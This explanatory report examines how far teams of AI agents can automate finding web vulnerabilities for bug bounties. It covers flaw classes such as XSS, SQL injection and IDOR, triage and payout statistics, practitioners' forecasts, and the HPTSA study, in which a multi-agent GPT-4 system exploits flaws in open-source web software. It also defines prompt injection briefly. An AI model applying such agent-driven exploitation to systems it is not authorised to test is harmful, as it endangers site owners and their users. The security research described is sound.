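# How far teams of AI agents can automate the search for web vulnerabilities, and which bugs may stay out of reach

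## How web vulnerabilities are found, reported and paid for

A web vulnerability is a flaw in a website or web application that lets someone read, change or break something its owner meant to protect. Companies pay outsiders to report software flaws through standing offers called bug bounty programmes. Sophos, in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, dates the first recognisable programme to 1995, when Netscape invited researchers to look for flaws in an early version of its browser. Many programmes are on platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and YesWeHack, which host the offers and help sort the incoming reports.

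Since early 2026, a good part of those reports has involved AI. Some security researchers expect AI agents to find most of the bugs that people now report for bounties. Others think that finding the remaining bugs will require systems close to general human competence. Both claims depend on what people report and who decides whether a report counts.

### Requests, sessions and roles

A web application is a program that runs on a company's servers and that people use through a browser or a phone. The browser sends a request, such as to show a page, change an address or pay an invoice, and the server sends back a response. Requests are not linked to one another by default, so after a login the server sends the browser a token, usually in a cookie, and the browser attaches it to every later request. The requests linked by that token form a session. Each session belongs to an account, and the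 account has a role, such as customer, shop assistant or administrator. The rules about who may do what make up the application's security model. Programmers write some of these rules into the code, but others are known only to the people who run the business.

Anyone can send a website a request that no button on its pages would produce. Much of web hacking consists of sending such requests and examining the responses.

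A tester working from outside sees only requests and responses, while one with the source code can find the line where a check is missing but must still work out whether a live server can reach it. Bounty hunters on commercial sites mostly work from outside. Sophos, a security company that runs its own programme, argues that this favours vendors, who can use AI to search their own code while outsiders can't see it. Open-source software is the exception, since everybody has the code. Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne's programmes with open-source code in scope have had even higher submission rates than the rest, and more duplicates, partly because many researchers run the same kind of AI scanner over the same files.

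### The main classes of flaw

A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with the same cause. In two of the oldest, the application lets text typed by a user run as instructions. In cross-site scripting (XSS), the instructions run in the browser. For example, someone leaves a guestbook comment containing page code, the site inserts it unchanged, and every later visitor's browser runs it. The code may only turn the rest of the page bold, but it can also act with the visitor's own session. In SQL injection, the instructions run in a database. For example, a customer called O'Brien types her surname into a search box and gets an error because the application pasted the apostrophe into its database query, where it marks the end of the name. An attacker can use the same flaw to change the query deliberately with a carefully written entry.

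Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Suppose a company's chat site creates link previews by fetching any address a user pastes. If a user pastes the address of the company's canteen menu, which only machines inside the company can open, the preview will show the menu. The same method could expose internal pages that contain sensitive information.

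Broken access control is any flaw that gives a user access to something the application's security model denies them. The most common form is called insecure direct object reference (IDOR). For example, a customer viewing order 1041 changes the number in the address bar to 1042 and sees a stranger's order, because the server checks only that the user is logged in and not whether the order is theirs.

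A business logic flaw lets someone use technically valid requests to get a result the owner never meant to allow. For example, a shop might offer free delivery on orders above £50, and a customer could add a coat to reach the limit, cancel the coat, and keep the free delivery. No part of the software malfunctioned, so whether this is a bug depends on what the shop intended.

A race condition is a bug that depends on timing. For example, a single-use voucher can work twice if two clicks arrive at the same instant and the server checks both before it marks the voucher as spent. Request smuggling is possible when requests pass through two servers in a row, as they do on most large sites, and the servers place the boundary between one request and the next at different points. The end of one user's request can then be treated as the start of the next user's.

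Hunters also chain weaknesses, using several in sequence to achieve an effect that none of them gives alone. The classes overlap too, so one person may file the order-number flaw as IDOR and another as improper access control. This makes any count by class less exact than it looks.

### From discovery to verdict

In May 2020 researchers at Code White, a German security company, were trying to build a tool for breaking into Sophos firewalls during tests for their clients. They found an SQL injection flaw and reported it through Bugcrowd at 22:48 UTC on 4 May. Sophos says it confirmed receipt in just over an hour, reproduced the flaw by 12:23 the next day and began sending out an automatic fix that day. On 16 May the researchers reported a possible way round the fix. Sophos released a second fix on 21 May and permanent fixes in June and July, and Code White published its write-up on 13 July.

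Sophos presents this case as a model of good practice, but most reports take longer. HackerOne (2026) puts the average time to resolve a valid report at 62 days, down from 135 two years earlier.

Reports go through triage before the flaws are fixed. YesWeHack (2026) describes its triage process in six steps. A triager completes the report's details and checks it against the programme's rules, above all its scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of flaw that the programme accepts. The triager then compares it with earlier submissions, repeats the researcher's steps to see whether the flaw is real, rates its severity, and advises the client on repair and reward. Programmes also ask researchers to do part of this work. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks them to read the scope and the list of ineligible findings before they submit, and to build a working proof of concept, a demonstration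 that the flaw does what the report claims.

A report that passes all these checks is valid. If it describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first, it is a duplicate and normally earns nothing. "Informative" means the report is true but not worth acting on, "not applicable" means it contains no flaw of the kind the programme wants, and the rest is spam. Lee writes that software agents on HackerOne now close the clear-cut cases in these categories and process close to half of all volume, and that a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. Plausible fakes take more work. Sophos engineers recently spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce a vivid submission that turned out to be invented.

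Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions it has received since December 2017, or 19%. HackerOne said in a press release that it had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, and that this rate had held steady through a record month in March 2026. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, later said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that submissions had grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports only 1.9 times, which means the valid share fell by about a third. The two statements can both be true only if the share dropped after March, or if "confirmed exploitable" and "valid" mean different things.

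The second explanation is quite possible, because platforms often count in different ways. CNews' *Итоги года на Standoff Bug Bounty* (2026) relays figures from Standoff, a Russian platform, showing that hunters filed 7,870 reports in 2025, of which 2,909 were unique and accepted for payment. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* says the same platform accepted 3,200 reports in the first nine months of that year. The nine-month count is higher than the full-year count, so "accepted" must have a looser meaning in Kommersant's figure. Anyone who claims that agents match some share of "bounty bugs" therefore needs to specify whether that means bugs filed, accepted or paid for.

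### Severity, money and reputation

Triagers usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on judgements of how easily an attacker could use it and how much harm would follow. Each score corresponds to a label, such as "medium" or "critical". Of YesWeHack's reports in 2025, 12% were critical, 31% high, 49% medium and 8% low.

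A bug's severity label largely determines the bounty, though the industry matters nearly as much. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, the median bounty at internet companies was $9,000 for a critical flaw, $3,750 for a high one, $950 for a medium and $250 for a low. The median for a critical flaw was $3,000 at telecoms companies and $60,000 at cryptocurrency firms. The average over all bounties was $1,090.

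Bounties also change over time. CNews' *Работайте бесплатно* (2026), relaying The Register, reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a sponsored programme on HackerOne, cut its reward for a critical flaw from $9,250 to $2,257 and for a medium one from $1,843 to $297. HackerOne answered that the programme's rewards adjust automatically to sponsors' contributions, and did not say whether a flood of AI-written reports had played a part. AI-written reports have more clearly affected other programmes. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended his bounty programme in January 2026 because of them, according to Kommersant, and in October Google paused reports to its open-source programme, saying that the great majority of the automated ones were invalid. Sprague told Help Net Security that she expects routine medium-severity bugs to earn less from now on. A bug's price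 is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and is likely to become a worse one if machines make some classes of bug easy to find.

Besides earning money, researchers gain points on bug bounty platforms for valid reports and lose them for bad ones. On YesWeHack, points can bring invitations to private programmes, where fewer researchers compete for the same bugs. HackerOne also publishes a score called Signal, roughly a researcher's average points per report, and programmes can set a minimum. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* explains that the project now requires a Signal of at least 1.0, after a holiday surge of poor reports exceeded what its team could handle.

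Points and earnings measure different things, which matters when someone cites a leaderboard as proof of skill. A researcher can accumulate points through many small, easy findings. Earnings give more weight to severity, but they depend heavily on whose systems the researcher picked, as the telecoms and cryptocurrency medians show. Earnings are also very unequal. In HackerOne's figures, the top researcher made $1,079,738 in twelve months, while the average was $39,500 and the median $13,800. Neither measure shows how many hours a researcher worked or how many bugs they missed.

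Disclosure programmes accept reports but pay nothing for them. Researchers get points, sometimes public thanks, and usually a promise that the organisation will not sue over good-faith testing. The programmes also give them a clear way to report flaws. In a survey by Bugcrowd (2026), 65% of hackers had at some time kept a flaw to themselves because they saw no clear way to report it. Lee notes that HackerOne now verifies a researcher's identity before it accepts a submission to a paid programme, while its disclosure programmes remain open to all. Unpaid programmes will therefore be easier for an automated system that files in bulk to enter, but a valid report there doesn't show whether anyone would have paid for it.

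### What people report

HackerOne breaks its valid reports down by class, for the same year to June 2025. The last column divides rewards by reports.

| Class, as HackerOne labels it | Valid reports | Rewards | Rewards per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13,197 | $8,377,704 | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | $8,797,644 | $1,001 |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | $4,682,524 | $584 |
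| Misconfiguration | 6,105 | $2,717,656 | $445 |
| Insecure direct object reference | 6,016 | $7,610,517 | $1,265 |
| Business logic errors | 2,001 | $2,262,840 | $1,131 |
| Improper authentication | 1,737 | $2,353,009 | $1,355 |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | $1,302,696 | $1,074 |
| Improper authorisation | 1,168 | $961,750 | $823 |
| Server-side request forgery | 822 | $1,521,303 | $1,851 |

HackerOne logged about 84,900 valid reports that year and paid out $81 million. XSS accounted for about 16% of the reports and 10% of the money. The three access-control labels (improper access control, IDOR and improper authorisation) together accounted for 19% of the reports and 21% of the money. Business logic errors made up just over 2% of reports, so a system could miss all of them and still cover most of what HackerOne accepts. Race conditions and request smuggling are not listed separately among the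 leading classes.

XSS reports fell 14% on the year before and SQL injection 23%, while IDOR rose 29% and business logic errors 19%. Some of the change is relabelling. HackerOne attributes the drop in improper authorisation to researchers and triagers choosing more precise names. The company also sells access to human researchers, and its commentary favours the flaws it thinks humans find best, so the counts are more reliable than the commentary. But the counts predate the wave of AI-driven reports, which Lee dates to February 2026. In the following year, to June 2026, HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports and paid $89.1 million.

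Other platforms report similar results, though they count different sets of flaws. Synack (2026), which sells security testing by vetted researchers and by its own AI product, classed 40.6% of more than 11,000 exploitable flaws found at its customers in 2025 as injection and 32.8% as broken access control. On Standoff, CNews reports, access control accounted for 58% of the high and critical flaws that year. XSS is the most common type overall, but access control makes up a larger share of severe flaws than of all flaws.

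### Scanners and agents

Automation in this field is much older than language models. A traditional web scanner follows the links on a site, fills every field it finds with test inputs from a fixed list, and compares the responses with known patterns. This works well when a flaw leaves a recognizable sign, such as a test input that comes back unchanged in the page, a database error message, or the version number of a program with a published hole. It works badly when spotting the flaw requires understanding what the response means. The page for order 1042 looks the same whether its owner or a stranger requests it, and the scanner has no information about who should be allowed to see it. The free-delivery trick also produces no error message for the scanner to match.

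Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), drawing on Synack's report, similarly reports that scanning catches known signatures but can miss logic flaws, misconfigurations and unexpected behaviour. Synack has an obvious interest in making this claim. In *The Rise of Autonomous Hackbots in Cybersecurity*, an article on HackerOne's website, Thacker calls scanners rigid compared with the newer systems but offers no measurements.

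Those newer systems are agents, language models that run in a loop with tools, sending a request, reading the result and choosing the next step. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. For hacking, Thacker lists a model, connections to browsers and testing programs, and the ability to operate a browser as a person would, because an agent has to understand all the features of a modern application before it can test them. Unlike a scanner, which only works through its list, an agent can notice that order numbers run in sequence, open a second account, and use it to request the first account's order. Developers often divide this work among several agents with separate roles, called an agent team.

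## What it would mean to match most bounty-submitted bugs, and who forecasts it

People who forecast that agents will soon find most bounty bugs can mean different things. "Most" can refer to the number of reports, the money paid for them or the range of vulnerability classes. It can mean most of the bugs people report in a year or most of the bugs that exist. The agent may work alone, or a skilled hacker may pick its targets and throw out its bad findings. The same agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and forecasters seldom specify which they mean.

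### Count, value and class

Suppose a bug bounty programme accepted 100 reports last year and paid $213,000 for them. Someone then runs an agent on the pre-fix versions of the same systems and compares its findings with the reports.

| Bounty per report | Accepted reports | Of these, the agent finds | Total paid | Value of the agent's finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 60 | 54 | $18,000 | $16,200 |
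| $1,500 | 30 | 12 | $45,000 | $18,000 |
| $15,000 | 10 | 1 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| All | 100 | 67 | $213,000 | $49,200 |

The agent has found 67% of the bugs by count and 23% by value. It missed nine of the ten reports that together earned 70% of the money. These prices are a little more spread out than real ones. A critical flaw earned 50 times as much as a low-severity one here, compared with 36 times in HackerOne's medians for internet companies.

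The agent's share by value can also change without anyone finding new bugs. If the invented programme cut its top bounty by 75%, to $3,750, that share would rise from 23% to 38%. The Internet Bug Bounty cut its own top bounty by roughly the same percentage.

Share by class is the loosest measure. If the three price bands were three classes of flaw, the agent would find 90% of the first, 40% of the second and 10% of the third. Its maker could truthfully say that it finds bugs in every class, but that would give little information about how many it misses.

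In HackerOne's figures for the year to June 2025, the five most common labels (XSS, improper access control, information disclosure, misconfiguration and IDOR) made up just under 50% of valid reports and about 40% of rewards. An agent that found everything under those five labels and nothing else would match about half of the valid reports. But improper access control and IDOR are both forms of broken access control, and the other three labels make up only 32% of reports. An agent that is good at XSS but can't tell whose data it is looking at will therefore have trouble reaching half.

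The measures diverged publicly in June 2025, when XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. It had submitted over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). A LessWrong post, *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, objected that the findings were mostly of one type, XSS, and that most of the programmes involved paid nothing. The post's author runs a competing company, but the objection is still fair, because rank on that leaderboard depends on points.

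### Reports in a year and flaws in the software

An agent's share of the reports that reach a platform in a year can be very different from its share of the flaws, known or unknown, that exist in an application at a given moment.

Suppose an application launches with 1,000 flaws. Hunters report 700 of them, and the owner fixes those. An agent would have found 560 of the 700, but it finds only three of the 300 that the hunters missed. The agent scores 80% against the hunters' reports, 1% against the flaws that remain, and 56% against the original 1,000. So an agent can match most of what people report and still score very low on a well-tested live site, because the bugs that both can find have already been fixed.

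The number of reports can also mislead. An agent may file as many valid reports as all human hunters combined but find different bugs. If the software has enough flaws, people and agents can both keep reporting them for years and rarely find the same ones. Whether that happens depends on how many flaws there are, which nobody can count directly.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Biologists have the same difficulty with frogs. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, explain how the security analyst Dan Geer borrowed one of the biologists' methods, called capture-recapture, about a decade ago. Catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. A week later catch 62, and find that 6 of them have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of it (6 out of 62) should be about the same as the marked share of the whole pond (41 out of N).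 That gives

N = 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs.

With bugs, two testers search the same application separately and then compare lists. If they got the same numbers, they would have found 97 different flaws between them and would estimate that about 327 more remain.

Duplicate reports on a bounty platform correspond to the marked frogs. A bot built by the bounty hunter Joseph Thacker and a partner produced 126 findings, of which 35 were duplicates, according to PentesterLab (2026). But the formula also needs the size of the first catch, which here is the total number of bugs that earlier hunters had reported on the same targets. Programmes do not usually publish that number.

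The bigger problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose an application has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and two testers each find half of the easy flaws and ten of the hard ones, for a total of 60 each. About 25 flaws will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 60 × 60 / 25 = 144, when the true number is 1,000. The estimate is too low because both testers favour the same easy flaws. It is likely to be far too low for two agents that run on the same model, because they will tend to try the same things. But if one tester looks only at payments and the other only at logins, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high.

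Geer's other method doesn't need marks. The owner fixes everything the first team finds, and then a second team puts in the same effort. If both teams catch the same fraction of what is there, the drop from the first catch (n₁) to the second (n₂) gives the original stock:

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If a first team finds 80 flaws and a second finds 60, the estimated total is 80² / (80 − 60) = 320, so the first team found a quarter of them. Aggarwal and Singh then suppose an AI system that finds 800 flaws on its first pass and 720 on its second, which gives an estimate of 8,000. They conclude that vulnerabilities have probably been dense all along and that people couldn't find them fast enough to notice.

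The 800 and the 720 are hypothetical, and the estimate is very sensitive to them. A second catch of 760 instead of 720 would double it to 16,000. Both writers are executives at HackerOne, which sells help with large numbers of findings and so benefits if customers believe many bugs remain to be found.

In early 2026 Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 over about 6,000 files of the Firefox browser, which security researchers had been examining for decades. In two weeks it filed 112 reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic says those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Even a heavily searched program can evidently still contain many vulnerabilities. But Firefox is an open-source browser, so these results don't settle how many flaws remain in a commercial web application that hunters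 can only see from outside.

Planting flaws is one way to know exactly how many there are to find. Aggarwal and Singh report that in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the best entrants found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% a year later. But organisers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so the contest can't measure how well an agent would find kinds of bug that nobody has thought of yet.

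### The person in the loop

*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out that XBOW has said a person was involved in every vulnerability it reported. According to the post, at best a well-paid researcher was checking whether each bug was real, and at worst the researcher was picking the interesting ones out of a long list.

This greatly affects what a share means. Suppose the agent in the invented programme raised 300 suspicions, and a person discarded 233 of them to leave the 67 good ones. The share by count is 67% with or without that person's review. But if the agent had worked alone, 78% of its reports would have been wrong, and any programme that requires a minimum Signal score would soon have stopped accepting them. People can also help earlier, by choosing targets, creating accounts or logging the agent in.

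In *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty*, Thacker wrote in February 2026 that he and most of the hunters he knew were already using coding agents to find bugs faster. Recent bounty reports are therefore partly the agents' work, which makes the forecast that agents will find most of what people report partly true by definition. The fairest comparison would use reports from before hunters commonly used agents, such as HackerOne's for the year to June 2025.

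A strict version of the forecast would therefore be that agents, with nobody filtering their output, would find more than half of the bugs in accepted reports that people filed before they had agents to help. None of the published forecasts below uses quite these terms.

### Thacker's forecasts

Thacker has published forecasts on this subject since 2023. He hunts bounties full time and says on his website that he has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, so he knows the work well. He also advises start-ups and may gain if people believe in the tools.

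Thacker made his first forecast in November 2023, in *AI Hacking Agents Will Outperform Humans*. He argued that the known ways to attack an application are finite in number and that top hackers could describe most of them. He thought that finding most bugs requires a method and a feel for context, but not great creativity. He concluded that a developer could write the hackers' advice about one vulnerability class into a long prompt, give the agent the means to alter requests and try things, and run as many copies as the budget allowed.

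He guessed that the first such agents would find about 2% of all the vulnerabilities in an application, whereas hunters would find about 70% of them when a new programme opened, a figure he openly made up. He thought agents might reach 5% or 10% within a year and would surpass people in perhaps five years or perhaps 20.

Thacker made an exception for what he called unknown attacks, which include new attacks on new technology and new attacks on existing technology. His example of the first kind was prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in outside text, such as an email. The second kind includes attacks developed by researchers at PortSwigger, a maker of web testing tools. He mentioned request smuggling and the single-packet attack, which makes race conditions much easier to trigger by having many requests reach a server at the same instant. He expected people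 to remain better at both kinds until language models surpass human intelligence in security research, and he had no doubt that they eventually would.

The exception covers only the invention of an attack. Once PortSwigger has published a technique, it is a known attack that a developer can describe in a prompt, and a hunter who uses it on a new site is not inventing an attack. Newly invented attacks probably account for very few bounty reports, though some of those reports may be very valuable.

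Thacker's next forecast came in an undated newsletter, *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends*, probably from 2025, since it mentions XBOW and Ethiack as current bots. He estimated that such bots could find maybe 1% of the vulnerabilities on a hardened live application, mostly simple, single-step bugs that are easy to verify. He expected that share to grow slowly, with a jump whenever a company worked out how to target a particular class of bug.

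Thacker also made two forecasts in the newsletter that are easier to check. He defined the "hackbot singularity" as the moment when a bot costs less to run than it earns in bounties, and expected a version with a person in the loop by the end of that year. He also thought the first team to do this well would report more than 500 real bugs within the year. He still expected people to be needed for the complex and weird bugs, which call for off-the-wall attempts or obscure knowledge.

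In February 2026, Thacker predicted that hunters would submit twice as many bugs across the platforms in 2026 as in 2025. He thought the number would then dwindle over the next year or two as companies ran the same agents on their own systems first.

If he is right about the decline, agents could lose their share of bounty-submitted bugs because they had become good at finding them. If the owner of the invented programme runs the agent before letting outsiders in, 67 of the 100 bugs never reach a hunter. The 33 that remain are worth almost $5,000 each on average, up from $2,130. The agent's share of them is zero, so anyone who looked only at bounty reports would wrongly conclude that agents can't find bugs.

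In *The Future of Bug Bounty*, Thacker also imagines an agent that costs $50 a day and catches 80% of the bugs people find. The text is undated and full of typos, and it looks like a draft he never properly published. He assumes the 80% figure without any measurement to support it, so it is better not to treat it as a forecast.

### Forecasts from the rest of the field

In January 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued about a new study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. In a penetration test, or pentest, a company hires people to try to break into its systems within a fixed time. The study found that an agent team outperformed nine out of ten professionals on a university network. One commenter estimated that automated scanners find the bottom 10% to 20% of an application's vulnerabilities and that agents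 might reach 40% to 50%, mainly by spotting signals for a person to investigate.

Another commenter disagreed about the ceiling, and thought developers were within 12 to 18 months of building agents that could produce 80% to 90% of the findings in a web pentest report. The commenter was probably Thomas Ptacek, who was active in the thread and had worked at the security firm Matasano, as the commenter had.

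However, a pentest report usually lists many minor weaknesses that a bounty programme would close as informative, and those are the easiest to find automatically. Agents that find 80% of what pentests report could therefore find well under 80% of the bugs in accepted bounty reports.

The same writer also pointed out that three excellent teams given the same application will find overlapping but different sets of vulnerabilities, so "what people find" varies from team to team. He proposed a test in which a reader sees three reports on the same application, two by agents and one by people or the other way round, and tries to pick the odd one out. He predicted that by the end of 2027 the reader wouldn't be able to. This is one of the few forecasts with both a date and a procedure, but the reports might seem alike to the reader even if one of them left out the most serious bug.

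A few months later, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek made a stronger forecast about work with source code. Willison (2026) quotes his prediction that coding agents would drastically change exploit development "within the next few months".

Companies that sell agents use other measures. In Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, de Moor recalls that in early 2024, before XBOW had compared its system with professional testers, he thought the system would take at least a year to reach a reasonable level and would then be about as good as a mediocre human tester.

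FireCompass' *AI Disrupting Application Pentesting Sooner Than Expected* claims that the company's agents now beat its own top researchers 60% to 70% of the time, with fewer than 2% false positives. But the win rate doesn't measure what share of bugs the agents find. An agent that finds six flaws beats a researcher who finds five, even if the agent missed all five of the researcher's flaws and those were more severe.

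*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects AI hacking ability to December 2027 using two measures. One is the score on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking contests. The other is a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a team of five top professionals. Converting a horizon into a share of bounty bugs would require knowing how long each bug took to find, but platforms publish points and payments, not hours.

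### How the forecasts have fared

The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thacker, November 2023 | Agents find 5–10% of an application's flaws | Late 2024 | Probably missed, but hard to measure |
| De Moor, early 2024, as recalled to Sequoia Capital | At least a year to reach a mediocre tester's level | Early 2025 | Too slow, by his own account |
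| Thacker, probably 2025 | One team reports over 500 real bugs | End of that year | Probably met |
| Thacker, probably 2025 | A bot with a skilled operator earns more than it costs | End of that year | Met, by his own account |
| Thacker, February 2026 | Twice as many bugs submitted as in 2025 | End of 2026 | Plausible for reports filed, less so for valid ones |
| Thacker, February 2026 | Reports then dwindle | 2027–2028 | Open |
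| Probably Ptacek, January 2026 | 80–90% of web pentest findings within reach | January–July 2027 | Open |
| Thacker, November 2023 | Agents surpass people | 2028–2043 | Open |

Thacker's own later estimate of about 1% for the bots of the day doesn't necessarily mean the first forecast was wrong, because he was then talking about hardened applications, from which hunters had already removed the common bugs. An agent could easily find 10% of the flaws in a new application and 1% in an old one. Judging the forecast fairly would require a test on applications that hunters hadn't yet searched.

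The forecast of 500 real bugs is better supported. XBOW had submitted over 1,000 reports by June 2025, so it would have met the forecast if about half of them were real. Only about a quarter of all reports to HackerOne are valid, but XBOW's researchers checked theirs before filing, so half is quite plausible. The newsletter's date is missing, though, and if Thacker wrote it after June, the forecast is less impressive because he was partly describing something that had already happened.

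In *We Built a Hackbot*, Thacker (2026) also judges his own forecast about costs. He dates the turning point to December 2025, when he says it became feasible for a skilled hacker to spend hundreds of dollars on a model and find bugs worth thousands. He is not a neutral judge, but *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, also describes a change around then. It reports an immense jump in the previous three or four months in models' ability to turn flaws into working attacks, and adds that systems in 2025 had mostly produced reports that nobody could reproduce.

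The doubling of submissions that Thacker forecast isn't due until the end of the year. The growth figures from HackerOne's chief executive don't settle whether it will happen, because they seem to compare monthly rates and Thacker was comparing whole years. HackerOne's count of valid reports rose only 9% in the year to June 2026, though most of that year came before the surge. Sophos, which receives such reports, describes the industry-wide surge as low-effort, AI-assisted submissions that clog the queues. Thacker may well be right about bugs submitted but wrong about bugs found.

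The forecasts that have done best were about volume and cost, which people can observe. Forecasts about shares of all flaws have been almost impossible to score. People in the trade who have admitted to surprise, such as de Moor and FireCompass, were surprised by how fast the agents improved. Both sell agents, so one would expect them to mention this.

### Where the claim about the remainder comes from

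The opposing view is that only systems with near-general capability will find the hard tail, the bugs that agents still miss after they find most of what people commonly report. This view seems to have no founding text and combines arguments from several authors, most of whom make weaker claims.

Thacker came close in 2023 when he made an exception for unknown attacks. But he set the threshold at better-than-human intelligence in security research, which a system might reach while still being poor at most other things.

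Other authors emphasise context. At the BSides Las Vegas security conference in 2025, speakers presented Marvin, a set of practice applications built around business logic flaws because AI systems have traditionally struggled to understand an application's context and business rules. But the speakers also planned to show that developers could train bots on Marvin to find such flaws, so they evidently thought more practice could fix the weakness.

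Metula (2026), who sells manual testing, wrote in March that people could no longer make a living from basic SQL injection, while those who understand business logic and think like an attacker were worth more than ever. HackerOne, which sells access to human testers, similarly concludes in *Agentic AI vs Human Pentesters Benchmarking* that testing should combine AI with human judgement, creativity and context. Both describe what customers should buy now, and neither gives a date by which agents should have caught up, so their claims can't be checked against a deadline as Thacker's can.

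Some sceptics think that today's models can't keep track of a program's memory and branches for long enough to discover attacks that require it. In the Hacker News thread, cookiengineer thought that language models forget too much to do this and can only repeat or translate attacks that people have already found. KurSix answered that an agent's scaffold can keep a record of what it has tried. Ptacek, posting as tptacek, added that the people who write the scaffold can put a lot of knowledge about attacks into it, and that human testers miss a lot too. If these replies are right, ordinary software can make up for at least part of the weakness without a more general model.

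Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* takes the most cautious position. It predicts that AI will clear up the obvious vulnerabilities first, and lists as unknown whether AI will be able to find the subtle and obscure ones.

These views point to a need for near-general capability only if we also assume that understanding a business or inventing an attack depends on broad abilities that neither practice on security tasks nor a better scaffold can supply. None of these authors argues for that assumption.

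## How a team of AI agents hunts for web bugs

The first AI agents for web hacking worked alone. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois showed that such an agent could exploit real, published vulnerabilities when it had a description of the flaw, but mostly failed without one.

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) explain why a single agent can struggle to find web bugs. Everything an agent reads and does goes into its context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time, and a web test fills it quickly. The agent also had trouble going back to try another kind of attack once it had started on one.

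Suppose a site has a login form, a search box and an administration area, and its only flaw is on a gallery page inside that area. An agent that starts with SQL injection on the login form may try one variation after another. By the time it gives up, the failed attempts have pushed what it saw of the rest of the site out of its context.

Zhu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the lone agent, divided the job among a team of agents. They called the system HPTSA, for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents".

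### How HPTSA divides the work

HPTSA starts with a planner, an agent that explores the site and decides which pages to attack and what kinds of flaw to look for. The planner sends instructions to another agent, the team manager, which assigns a task to a specialist agent that looks for one class of flaw. After the specialist reports back, the manager can run it again with more detailed instructions or use a different specialist, so no specialist has to decide when to switch to another kind of attack.

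HPTSA has six specialists. One looks for XSS and another for SQL injection. A third looks for cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. A fourth looks for template injection, in which a user's text runs as instructions in the software that assembles the pages. The fifth operates ZAP, a free web scanner, and the sixth is a general web hacker for everything else.

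All six specialists can use a browser, a command line and files. The researchers gave each one five or six documents about its subject and a prompt with details such as the login for a test account. They also stripped images and styling from the pages, because page code made up most of the text the agents had to read.

One run on flusity, a free program for managing website content, shows how the manager and specialists work together. The manager ran the XSS specialist three times. The first time, it logged in and stopped with a list of ideas. The second time, it found an XSS flaw, but not the one the researchers had in mind. The third time, it explored the administration menus and found the intended flaw in a gallery add-on. The SQL injection specialist then failed three times. By then the reports pointed to the administration area, so the manager told the CSRF specialist to focus on the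 menus there, and it succeeded on the first of its three runs.

### HPTSA's results

The researchers tested HPTSA on 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software: four XSS flaws, three SQL injections, two CSRF flaws and five others, such as mistakes in authorisation. All were of medium severity or higher. They became public between February and May 2024, after the stated knowledge cutoff of the GPT-4 version that ran the agents, so the model had probably not read about them. "Zero-day" here means that a flaw was unknown to the model, although the term normally means that it is unknown to the people who run the software.

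HPTSA succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. Zhu and colleagues checked each success by reading the agents' logs. They give most of the other results as ratios, which match the counts below assuming five attempts at each flaw.

| Set-up, all with GPT-4 | Successes in 70 attempts | Flaws exploited at least once, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | 13 | 6 |
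| HPTSA without the documents | 6 | 5 |
| HPTSA with one general agent in place of the specialists | 6 | 3 |
| A lone agent | 3 | 3 |
| Specialists picked at random, without the hierarchy | 1 | 1 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 4.3×" the performance of earlier agents comes from comparing 13 successes with three. Over five attempts, the gain was only twofold, from three flaws to six. The researchers treat this as the main result, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

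With so few flaws, a difference of one or two successes could easily be luck, but the drop from 13 to one is much harder to explain by luck. The specialists were apparently of little use unless something sent them to the right place with the right instructions. But HPTSA also had more chances than the lone agent, because a single attempt could include many specialist runs, as it did on flusity, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of trying more often.

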